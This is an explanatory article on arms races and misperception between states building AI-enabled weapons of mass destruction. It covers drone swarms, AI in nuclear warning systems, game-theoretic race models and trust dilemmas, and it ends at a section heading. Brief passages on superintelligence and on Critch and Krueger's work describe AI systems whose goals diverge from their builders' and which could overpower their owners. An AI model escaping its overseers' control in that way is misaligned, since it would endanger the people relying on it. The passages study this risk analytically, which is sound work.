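# Arms races and miscommunication between states developing AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction

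## What AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction are, and the terms of the debate

An AI-enabled weapon of mass destruction is a weapon able to kill on a mass scale whose design, targeting, warning or release depends on artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include a nuclear force that relies on machine learning to detect an incoming attack, a pathogen designed with an AI model's help, and a very large group of armed drones that pick their own targets. The United States, China and Russia are among the biggest investors in military AI and regard one another as rivals. The fear is that a state afraid of falling behind will field such a weapon before it can control it, and that rivals will misread each other as they compete.

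### What counts as mass destruction

"Weapon of mass destruction" is a loosely defined term. A United Nations definition from the 1940s covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, objects that this sets no lower limit on destructive effect. An assassin killed the dissident Georgi Markov with a single pellet of the toxin ricin, and a handgun would also qualify if compared with that use of a toxin. Kallenborn also cites the analyst Seth Carus, who counted 20 definitions in the US government alone. Some define the term by type of weapon (nuclear, biological and chemical, with radiological or high-explosive weapons in some versions), while others define it by effect, which would include the hijacked airliners of September 2001.

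Politicians can also stretch the label. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order declaring illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction, according to Axios' *Trump designates fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction* (2025). He was the first US president to classify a narcotic that way, and Jacobson (2025) pointed out that the definition in US law would have to expand to cover fentanyl.

For war between states, a weapon's effect matters more than whether it is on the list, but there is no agreed number of deaths that counts as "mass" destruction. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke set the threshold for a global catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions of the world, over a period of minutes to several years. By their figures, the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people, so neither would meet that threshold.

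### Four places where AI comes in

Nuclear weapons carry the highest stakes. States can use AI in nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, networks and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use), in targeting, and in the vehicles that deliver the weapons. In *AI and International Security*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas writes that AI is attractive for early warning because image-recognition software can flag unusual movements of troops or equipment, and other models can sort radar signals quickly. But a system working from imperfect data could mistake ordinary human activity for preparation to attack, leading a state to put its forces on higher alert for no reason.

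Both Cold War superpowers considered automating parts of this work and concluded that people had to check the information and make the launch decision. Puscas expected the nuclear powers to be slow to use AI in command, because the technology is unpredictable, and readier to use it in delivery, for example in uncrewed aircraft. This route therefore exists in part, but outsiders cannot say how large that part is because the nuclear powers keep their current use of AI secret. Most governments are worried enough that in 2025 a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it (Arms Control Today, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

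AI would help develop biological and chemical weapons in the laboratory, long before anyone used them. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, illustrates how AI can speed up research with the example of protein structure prediction, which bears on biosecurity. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, researchers would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached within a few years. Such general tools already exist, but a mass-casualty weapon designed with them is still an anticipated danger. In November 2025, the paper reported early signs that AI could help create pathogens able to cause a pandemic, but no sign that it yet let a small group threaten a whole society's survival. A state that already employs weapons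 scientists would start with more expertise than such a group.

Very advanced AI might also be a strategic weapon in itself. The Los Alamos paper's argument for this is about cost. Some military problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check, such as finding a code-breaking algorithm or a new way to identify undersea vehicles. Half a dozen specialists might spend a year and a million dollars on one long-shot idea. AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so a state can try many ideas even if each is very unlikely to work. Whoever has the most computing power might then stumble on a way to stop a rival from retaliating against an attack. Generous and colleagues knew of no breakthrough on that scale, but added that a government which had made one would hide it. They also list an AI system outside anyone's control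 as a possible threat on the level of a hostile state. Strictly speaking, the AI here is a means of obtaining or disarming weapons of mass destruction and may kill nobody directly, but a rival would have much the same reason to fear it.

The remaining category is massed autonomous weapons, above all drone swarms. In a swarm, the drones exchange information and adjust their behaviour to one another. Drones that people steer separately, or that follow a fixed program, are not a swarm, however many there are. Armies already use small swarms. The Ukrainian firm Swarmer has flown one scout and two bombers under a single operator in combat and has tested groups of up to 25, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times. People still choose the targets in most of these systems. At a 2026 demonstration in Maryland, an operator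 marked five points on a tank and pressed a button, and five drones flew the last 200 metres on their own, according to InternetUA's summary of a *Bloomberg* report (2026).

Karpenko (2026), in *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием*, relays a report in The Times that US contractors have demonstrated autonomous networks of more than 100 craft and that the Pentagon is working towards 500. Using such a network in battle is harder than demonstrating one. Some Ukrainian analysts in early 2026 thought mature swarms of even a few dozen drones were two or three years off, mostly because it is hard to extend the radio networks that let them share data. Swarms that could kill a large part of a city's population are still only forecast.

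### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

The argument that autonomous weapons can be weapons of mass destruction gained wide attention in 2017 with *Slaughterbots*, a short film from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. The film shows tiny drones with facial recognition and small explosive charges tracking down and killing people. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who made the film, said that autonomous weapons automatically become weapons of mass destruction because an attacker can launch as many as he likes.

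To decide whether drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction, Kallenborn uses three criteria that separate such weapons from ordinary ones. The first is the degree of harm, which swarms meet because 10,000 drones carrying large bombs and missiles would exceed virtually any threshold. The second is moral. A nuclear blast or a cloud of gas cannot spare civilians, but a swarm under human direction can, so it does not meet this criterion. A fully autonomous swarm, which both moves and selects targets by itself, does meet it, because in Kallenborn's view the software could not reliably tell a rifle from a rake, let alone a soldier from a farmer who owns a rifle. The third is the method of killing, which no swarm meets because drones kill with bullets and explosives, as conventional weapons do. He concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms are the only swarms that count as weapons of mass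 destruction.

He concedes that a threat has to be reliable to deter anyone, and that swarms face many defences, including jamming, machine guns and nets. One inventory he cites listed 537 counter-drone systems on the market. But classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have legal consequences even if they were a weak deterrent. The treaties on the seabed and outer space restrict weapons of mass destruction without defining them, so they would apply to swarms that fell under the term.

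Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology, had already dismissed the film's scenario as science fiction in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he considered questionable to fanciful. Two concern terrorists and have little bearing on rival states. The two that matter here are that governments would mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction and that no effective defence exists.

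The point about defence now looks weaker. Iran's Shahed-136 drones cost about $35,000 each, while the American interceptors that shoot them down cost $4 million to $12 million each, according to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*. Most of the drones still fail to get through, but successive waves have badly depleted the stock of interceptors. These waves are mostly not swarms in Kallenborn's sense. The technical director of the German security agency Zitis, quoted by Karpenko, doubts that existing air defences could cope with attacks by thousands of coordinated drones.

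Maas, Matteucci and Cooke use cost to assess whether governments would want such a weapon. They use the physicist Anthony Aguirre's estimate of $100 per micro-drone. If half the drones fail, killing or injuring 100,000 people takes 200,000 drones, which cost $20 million, and doubling that to pay for delivery gives $40 million. A Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million and is far more destructive. A state that already has nuclear weapons therefore gains little from a swarm built for massacre, though a state without them might still want one because drones need no fissile material.

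Maas and colleagues also doubted that factories could produce enough drones, but this part of their case now looks weak. They cited a 2019 forecast that worldwide purchases of attack drones would total about 2,000 over a decade. The American company Auterion has since supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of kits that add AI to drones. The Week reports that drones inflict up to 90% of Russian casualties, which number tens of thousands a month. Drones already kill and maim very large numbers of people, although they are not officially classified as weapons of mass destruction. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the talks have made little progress, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

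Part of this dispute is over how many people a weapon must be able to kill to count as a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn thinks swarms could match the death toll of Hiroshima. Maas and his co-authors, who quote him on this, consider a threshold of a million deaths and think swarms are unlikely to reach it soon. Both can be right, since they use different thresholds. An armed, fully autonomous swarm of many thousands of drones would qualify, but no state has shown one yet. On present evidence, the nuclear route is much more serious. By one estimate that Maas and his co-authors cite, the US war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the target countries alone.

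### Deterrence, escalation and misunderstanding

An arms race is a rapid military build-up by two or more states, each driven by the other's build-up. Whether today's competition in military AI fits that description is disputed. Greed or a plan of conquest can start an arms race, but so can a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to defend itself make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. For example, if a state builds missile defences to protect its cities, its neighbour may fear that they are meant to block retaliation after a first strike, and build more missiles. Game theorists have built formal models of the security dilemma.

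Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. The United States used threats of nuclear retaliation, some open and some implied, to discourage a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Such threats depend on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. A missile submarine hidden at sea provides this capability because it could fire back even after every missile silo at home was destroyed. An AI breakthrough in finding submarines would therefore alarm the state that owns them, even if the state that made the breakthrough had no intention of attacking.

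Escalation is an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict, and a state can escalate without wanting to. Puscas separates three ways it happens, and Morgan, Mueller and colleagues (2008), in *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND study, use the same three terms:

- Deliberate escalation: a state knowingly crosses a rival's threshold, as when a government losing a conventional war fires one nuclear weapon over the sea to frighten its enemy into stopping.
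- Inadvertent escalation: a state acts on purpose but does not know that the act crosses a rival's threshold, as when it bombs a radar to protect its aircraft and the rival was using that radar to watch for nuclear attack.
- Accidental escalation: an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act does the damage, as when a faulty targeting system fires on a foreign ship that nobody had ordered it to attack.

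The categories can overlap in a crisis. One side's system may malfunction, and the other side may mistake the malfunction for an attack and deliberately retaliate.

That last mistake is a misperception, a false belief about a rival's intentions, capabilities or actions. Miscommunication is only one cause of misperception, and occurs when a message or signal is not sent, not received, not believed or wrongly understood. If a government overrates a rival's AI because its own spies exaggerate, it has misperceived the rival, but there was no miscommunication between them. If the rival explains over a hotline that a missile launch is a test and the government thinks this is a trick, communication has failed. The distinction matters for remedies because a better hotline does not correct bad intelligence, and may not help much with distrust either.

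### The claim in three steps

Together, these terms form a causal claim that competition leads states to field unsafe weapons, misunderstanding leads to war with those weapons, and coordination between rivals can prevent either step.

Each part of this argument is open to doubt. Puscas thinks that talk of a global race could lead states to rush AI into nuclear systems, but she also describes nuclear forces as historically reluctant to adopt digital technology at all. She notes that accidental wars and inadvertent escalation have been relatively rare, because leaders under great tension have usually looked for a way out. She worries that autonomous weapons could fight too fast for anyone to find one. The parts are also less closely linked than the short version suggests. A well-tested weapon can still cause a war if a rival misreads it, and a malfunction can kill people before any misunderstanding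 occurs.

Among forms of coordination, an agreement to test weapons before fielding them would address the first step, and a hotline or advance notice of exercises would address the second. Hotlines and advance notice are confidence-building measures, voluntary actions that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Limits on weapons usually require verification, which means checking that other states are keeping the agreement. Verification is difficult for AI-enabled weapons because software is hard to inspect.

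No war of this kind has happened, and governments keep the most relevant systems secret, so all the evidence is indirect. It consists of formal models, the history of past arms races and false alarms, surveys and wargames with human players, simulated crises played by AI systems, and the public record of what governments build and which agreements they sign.

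## Models of racing: why fear of losing lowers safety

A race model is a mathematical game in which each competitor decides how much caution to give up for a better chance of finishing first. Such models can show which conditions make players reckless even when all of them fear a disaster. Because their conclusions are deduced from assumptions, they cannot establish that any government is racing.

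*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that several later ones extend. It describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but offers the model for any technology race in which the first to reach the goal gains a large advantage. The model applies to two states hurrying to field an AI-enabled weapon to the extent that fielding it first would bring such an advantage.

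### A race between two teams

Each team starts with some capability, c, which represents its skill and resources. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety reduces its progress by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins and builds its system, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Only the winner's safety matters, because no other team builds a system.

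In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a margin Δ and chooses safety s. The laggard can still win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, so that its extra corner-cutting outweighs the leader's head start. Its payoff is then about s − Δ, the probability that its hurried system works. If it accepts defeat, its payoff is (1 − e)s, which is the probability that the leader's system works multiplied by what the leader's success is worth to the laggard.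 It accepts defeat as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, Δ/e, capped at 1.

In the following three cases, the technology and the leader's 0.3 lead are the same, and only the enmity between the teams differs. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader raised its safety to 0.4, the laggard could win by dropping to just under 0.1. That would give the laggard nearly a 10% chance of success, whereas losing would be worth nothing to it. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The laggard could still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because it values the leader's success at half of 0.6, which is also 0.3. If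 enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution and the risk disappears.

The laggard never overtakes the leader in this model. The leader causes any disaster by cutting corners on safety to stay ahead. A narrower lead makes disaster more likely. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the chance is 90%.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when teams know less. In one version each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and in another no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought the second version was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

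The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they don't know any team's strength, including their own, because none of them can tell whether it needs to skimp on safety. Once teams know their own strength, only the weak ones skimp, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When teams also know each other's strength, the winner skimps whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak.

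More competitors raise the risk in nearly every case. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than corner-cutting. Adding teams then makes it more likely that the winner is highly capable and therefore careful.

According to the paper's summary, danger increases the more teams know, but its formulas do not always show this. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing (50%), but it is higher with private knowledge (78%) than with full knowledge (67%).

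Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that whether public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge depends on how much luck affects who wins. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. They let the weaker performer win sometimes, and call the degree to which performance settles the outcome the "decisiveness" of the race. If decisiveness is low, a state that skimps on safety gains little extra chance of winning, so it skimps less. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier only when decisiveness is above 6 on their scale. At that level, a state with a performance lead of 0.3 wins about 86% of the time. When decisiveness is lower, public knowledge is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind tries less hard.

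They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as the route to success becomes clear. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American scientists knew enough to forecast how much longer the bomb would take, and secrecy and spending had grown. By this reasoning, openness about capabilities helps early in a race but may do harm near the end.

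Two missile-age cases illustrate how accurate information can slow a race or speed it up. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production in 1957, and the United States, believing itself behind, built faster. In 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that accurate information about such a wide gap would have calmed the Americans. In the second case, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, which accurately showed that the gap was narrow, and the United States sped up its own programme. Both cases were picked to fit the model's categories, and they are better evidence about speed than about safety, because a state can build missiles quickly without building them carelessly.

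Recent work adds a reason to want more openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), which models a race between AI companies, describes related work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. Those firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. The Armstrong model cannot show this effect because its teams choose only once and so cannot respond to each other's restraint.

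Gan also considers an extreme form of openness, in which every company publishes its technical findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Learning a rival's position may make a government race harder, but getting the rival's technology as well removes the reason to race. Military rivals are very unlikely to share that much, and Gan concedes that even companies publish late and leave things out.

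### Frustrated laggards and safer weapons

In the Armstrong model, close races are the most dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different conclusion for some races. In their model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster is the worst outcome for both states, and the more hostile they are to each other, the worse it is to lose.

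If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to have much chance, the laggard waits. Risk then rises if it catches up, much as Armstrong and colleagues would expect. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology might work, the laggard gambles on a system it barely understands, because waiting probably means losing. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the overall risk falls. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, gives only part of this result when it summarises the model as a warning about closely matched competitors.

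The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what a laggard can do. In the Armstrong model, the laggard never deploys anything, so its recklessness matters only because it frightens the leader. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can deploy what it has. That seems more realistic for weapons, since a state with second-rate AI can still connect it to its missiles.

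Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples with low enmity, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above that level the laggard holds off, and above about 20% the leader does too. An engineering advance that cut the risk from 18% to 16% would therefore lead both sides to deploy and raise the total risk. Economists call this risk compensation. It matters most between states that would otherwise have held back. Bitter enemies may be ready to deploy anyway, in which case a safer weapon lowers the total risk.

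This result is relevant to fully autonomous weapons. Stafford and colleagues suggest that major militaries have held back from them partly because they fear terrible mistakes, and that modest progress on reliability could persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough even though substantial risks remain.

All three models agree about enmity. More of it never lowers the risk, and usually raises it.

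### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The usual argument that states cannot stop racing rests on a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to work at RAND in the 1950s. In this game, two states each choose whether to test a new weapon thoroughly or rush it into service. Each state ranks the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: it rushes while the other tests, both test, both rush, and it tests while the other rushes. Rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states rush, even though both would have preferred that neither did.

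*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, weighted by how intense the rivalry is. Safety work slows capability growth, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, and each country cuts safety to the minimum it can. This conclusion follows logically, but it is nearly assumed from the start because the formula for security contains only relative capability. In the model, an AI disaster does not reduce the security of the country that causes it.

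The choice changes if every state believes that an unsafe weapon would also destroy its builder. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states know this and care above all about survival. But a system able to overpower every rival military could also overpower its owner's military if the owner lost control of it. The paper adds that a frightened rival might attack before the system was finished. On these assumptions, a state that trusted its rival not to build superintelligence would not want to build it either.

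They call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table swaps these last two numbers, which contradicts the text.) A state still does better by racing if its rival races (1 instead of 0), but it does much better by holding back if its rival holds back (10 instead of 2).

What a state does therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If that probability is p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back whenever p is above one in nine. Because this threshold is so low, Katzke and Futerman think that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work. But their argument depends mostly on mutual restraint being worth 10, an illustrative number that nobody has measured. If it were worth 3,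 p would have to be above one in two.

Fear of a shared disaster is not enough by itself to make a government hold back. In another of their examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally bad. A government that cares only about survival will build, even though it believes that doing so carries a 10% risk of disaster for humanity. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building was below 10%.

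Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a disaster has to be before the game changes. Two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of disaster if they win, or to pause, with no risk. The size of the disaster is measured against the value of a safe win. For evenly matched states, with a winner who takes everything and little luck involved, their formulas give these results:

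- If a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma, and each will pause if it expects the other to.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever its rival does.

If the loser can still expect 30% of the winner's benefit, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, which resembles the frustrated laggard of Stafford and colleagues. "Pausing" here is better read as going slowly enough to be safe, because when both states pause, one of them still wins.

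These thresholds suggest that the answer differs from weapon to weapon. A government that expected a failed superintelligence to kill everyone would consider that outcome far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. It might also expect great harm from an engineered pathogen that could spread back to its makers. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention this danger as one proposed reason why states have rarely used biological weapons. A drone swarm that malfunctioned would mostly kill people near the battlefield, and an attacker might accept that risk. The prisoner's dilemma therefore describes swarms better than it describes superintelligence. AI in nuclear warning systems is harder to classify, because a false alarm could lead to the destruction of both countries, but a government may think the chance too small to affect its decision much.

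Other recent models also differ on how far shared danger solves the problem. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks to everyone's survival could create conditions for cooperation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that both gain from mutual restraint but still have an incentive to advance in secret, and an agreement between them lasts only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rational state would have no reason to cheat unless it thought its rival was cheating. This disagreement depends mainly on whether a secret lead would be worth having. If the leader could expect to control what it built, the lead would be worth having and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

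### What if the builders misjudge the danger?

Every player in these models knows how risky its own system is. Real developers may not, and their mistakes are unlikely to cancel out, because among states with comparable systems, one that underestimates the danger will tend to deploy first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

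In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) class unsafe development races as a hazardous social condition, meaning a background circumstance that makes a catastrophe more likely. They treat the deployment that causes the catastrophe separately and distinguish several ways it could happen. Developers may fail to coordinate with one another, or may not recognise how powerful a system is or that its goals differ from their own. Somebody may also release a dangerous system involuntarily or on purpose.

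A military might deploy an AI system in the mistaken hope of controlling it. In Critch and Krueger's scheme, this is a failure to recognise the system's power or goals, and it could happen without a rival. A race makes the mistake more likely because the tests that might correct it take time. In the Armstrong model, the same decision would be a calculated gamble. Lower enmity would discourage a gamble, but an overconfident general would need better tests and someone with the authority to act on the results. Critch and Krueger also argue that AI could threaten humanity's survival without reaching human-level intelligence, so the problem could arise before superintelligence.

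### Testing the other assumptions

Weapons races seldom end when one state wins, as they do in the Armstrong model. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. If a loser can catch up, winning is worth less, so states have less reason to skimp on safety. But more states then end up with the weapon, and each of them can cause an accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled a race in which the loser also carries out risky tests, the chance of disaster went up. Each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the protection, so all of them are less careful.

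*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) moves further from the assumption that one winner takes the whole prize. Its teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and a team that ignores safety may be found out and lose its customers. This describes commercial AI reasonably well but fits secret weapons badly, because the public may never learn which programme ignored safety.

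The models also assume that safety reduces speed, which is not always true. An army would want to fix a targeting system that fires on its own troops, for example, because such a system is also a poor weapon. Safety and speed conflict most when the safeguard is itself a delay, such as a second check on a warning or a requirement for a leader's approval. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He wanted them to be able to act even if they could not reach him, although he knew this raised the risk of someone lower down starting a nuclear war by mistake. States face the same choice when they use AI to speed up military decisions.

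Treating safety as a single choice is also a simplification. Gan separates how fast companies develop AI from how much of their resources they put into making it safe, and finds that speed matters more. In his main scenario, racing companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each of them to put a quarter of its computing power into safety lowers this to about 54%, while an agreed slower pace lowers it to about 4%. The 75% is a starting assumption taken from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between scenarios is more informative than the percentages themselves. Slowing down helps only because people use the extra time to learn how to make AI safer, and if they learned nothing, they would live with a dangerous system for longer.

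Another assumption is that a state is a single player with a single set of interests. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their own model, noting that American governments face an election every four years and may prefer quick results to long-term safety. In the United States, private companies build the most capable AI, and they race each other as well as China, so a government willing to wait for its rival could still find its own companies racing ahead. In Gan's model, three companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Each company wants the commercial rewards but bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

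States may also differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind less than democracies, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. Their evidence is thin, but the model's result applies to any two states that differ in this way. A careful state lowers its own safety when it faces a careless one, so the careless state makes both more dangerous. A careful state that wrongly believed its rival was careless would also lower its safety.

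## Models of misperception: how two states that want peace can still arm or strike

Two states can each prefer that neither builds a new weapon, yet both still build it because neither is sure what the other will do. Most race models assume that states want to get ahead. Political scientists and economists have also modelled states that would be content to stay level, and have found several ways these states can end up in an arms race or a war. Like the race models, these models can explain how harm might occur but not how often it has occurred.

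### The security dilemma and the spiral

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about men hunting a stag. If every man keeps to his post, they catch it and all eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he eats rabbit and the others go hungry. Every man would rather have stag, but he will stay at his post only if he expects the others to stay at theirs. A state in the same position ranks the outcomes from best to worst: neither side arms, only it arms, both arm, and only its rival arms. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has the same ranking.

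Governments sometimes miss the best outcome because they never consider it. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He weighed what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis notes that Nicholson omitted the possibility that neither country would build.

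Hostility can then reinforce itself through two failures of empathy. Leaders know that their own weapons are defensive and assume that their rival knows it too. When the rival objects or arms in response, they conclude that it must be planning an attack, since it had nothing to fear. Jervis's example is US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who assured the Senate in 1949 that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty, implying that any Soviet protest would be evidence of aggressive plans.

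Jervis warns against always assuming the best. British leaders in the 1930s were so aware of how mistrust had contributed to the First World War that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and Jervis writes that their policy "helped destroy Europe".

The dilemma is more severe when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. If defence is easier, a state can make itself much safer while making its neighbours only slightly less safe. If defensive weapons are recognisable, a state can show that it means no harm by buying only those. Leaders' beliefs about these conditions can matter more than the facts. In 1914, leaders hurried to attack because they thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, when in fact trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage.

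### What false alarms do to two peaceful states

Invented payoffs that follow Jervis's ranking show how mistaken suspicion can lead a state to arm even when it would prefer mutual restraint. A state gets 4 if both sides restrain themselves, 3 if it arms alone, 2 if both arm and 0 if it alone restrains itself. If p is the probability that the rival restrains itself, the expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from arming. Restraint is at least as good as arming when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least two thirds.

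Now suppose that 80% of states are peaceful and have these payoffs, while the other 20% are hostile and always arm. Each state's intelligence service assesses the rival and reports either an alarm or an all-clear. It reports an alarm for 90% of hostile states and, by mistake, for 20% of peaceful ones. The two services make their mistakes independently.

- After an all-clear, the rival is peaceful with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.02), or 97%. But a peaceful rival has a 20% chance of having received a false alarm of its own, in which case it will arm. The chance that it restrains itself is therefore 0.97 × 0.8, or about 78%. This is above two thirds, so the state restrains itself.
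- After an alarm, the rival is peaceful with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.18), or 47%. This is below two thirds, so the state arms.
- Two peaceful states both stay unarmed only if neither receives a false alarm. The chance of this is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so they fail 36% of the time.

Neither government has made an error of judgement in those cases. Each has done the sensible thing with the information it had.

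| False-alarm rate | Chance that the rival restrains itself, after an all-clear | Peaceful pairs that fail to stay unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 10% |
| 10% | 88% | 19% |
| 20% | 78% | 36% |
| 30% | 68% | 51% |
| 35% | 63% (too low) | 100% |

Restraint collapses suddenly. If x is the chance that a peaceful state does not set off a false alarm, a state that has received an all-clear will restrain itself only if 0.8x²/(0.8x + 0.02) is at least two thirds. That requires x to be at least 0.69, so the limit is a false-alarm rate of about 31%. Just below it, 48% of peaceful pairs still stay unarmed. Just above it, none do, because even a state with good news about its rival expects that the rival may have had bad news about it. (Above 45%, alarms carry so little information that peaceful states could safely agree to ignore them.)

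In this example, poor intelligence is worse than none. Without reports, each state would put the chance of a peaceful rival at 80%, which is enough for restraint, and two peaceful states could stay unarmed every time. Including its losses to hostile states, a peaceful state would average 3.2 without intelligence and about 2.9 with a service that has a 20% false-alarm rate. The service is worth having only if that rate is below about 10%. But a state that already has such a service cannot get the benefit of having no intelligence by ignoring its reports, because an alarm is real evidence that the rival is hostile.

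The worked example resembles a 1997 model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who divided states into greedy ones and security seekers. Baliga and Sjöström note in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that security seekers in that model have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. States in Kydd's model also act more than once, so a state's early decision to arm or hold back gives its rival evidence about its motives. The states in the worked example choose only once, so they can't learn about each other's motives this way.

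### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

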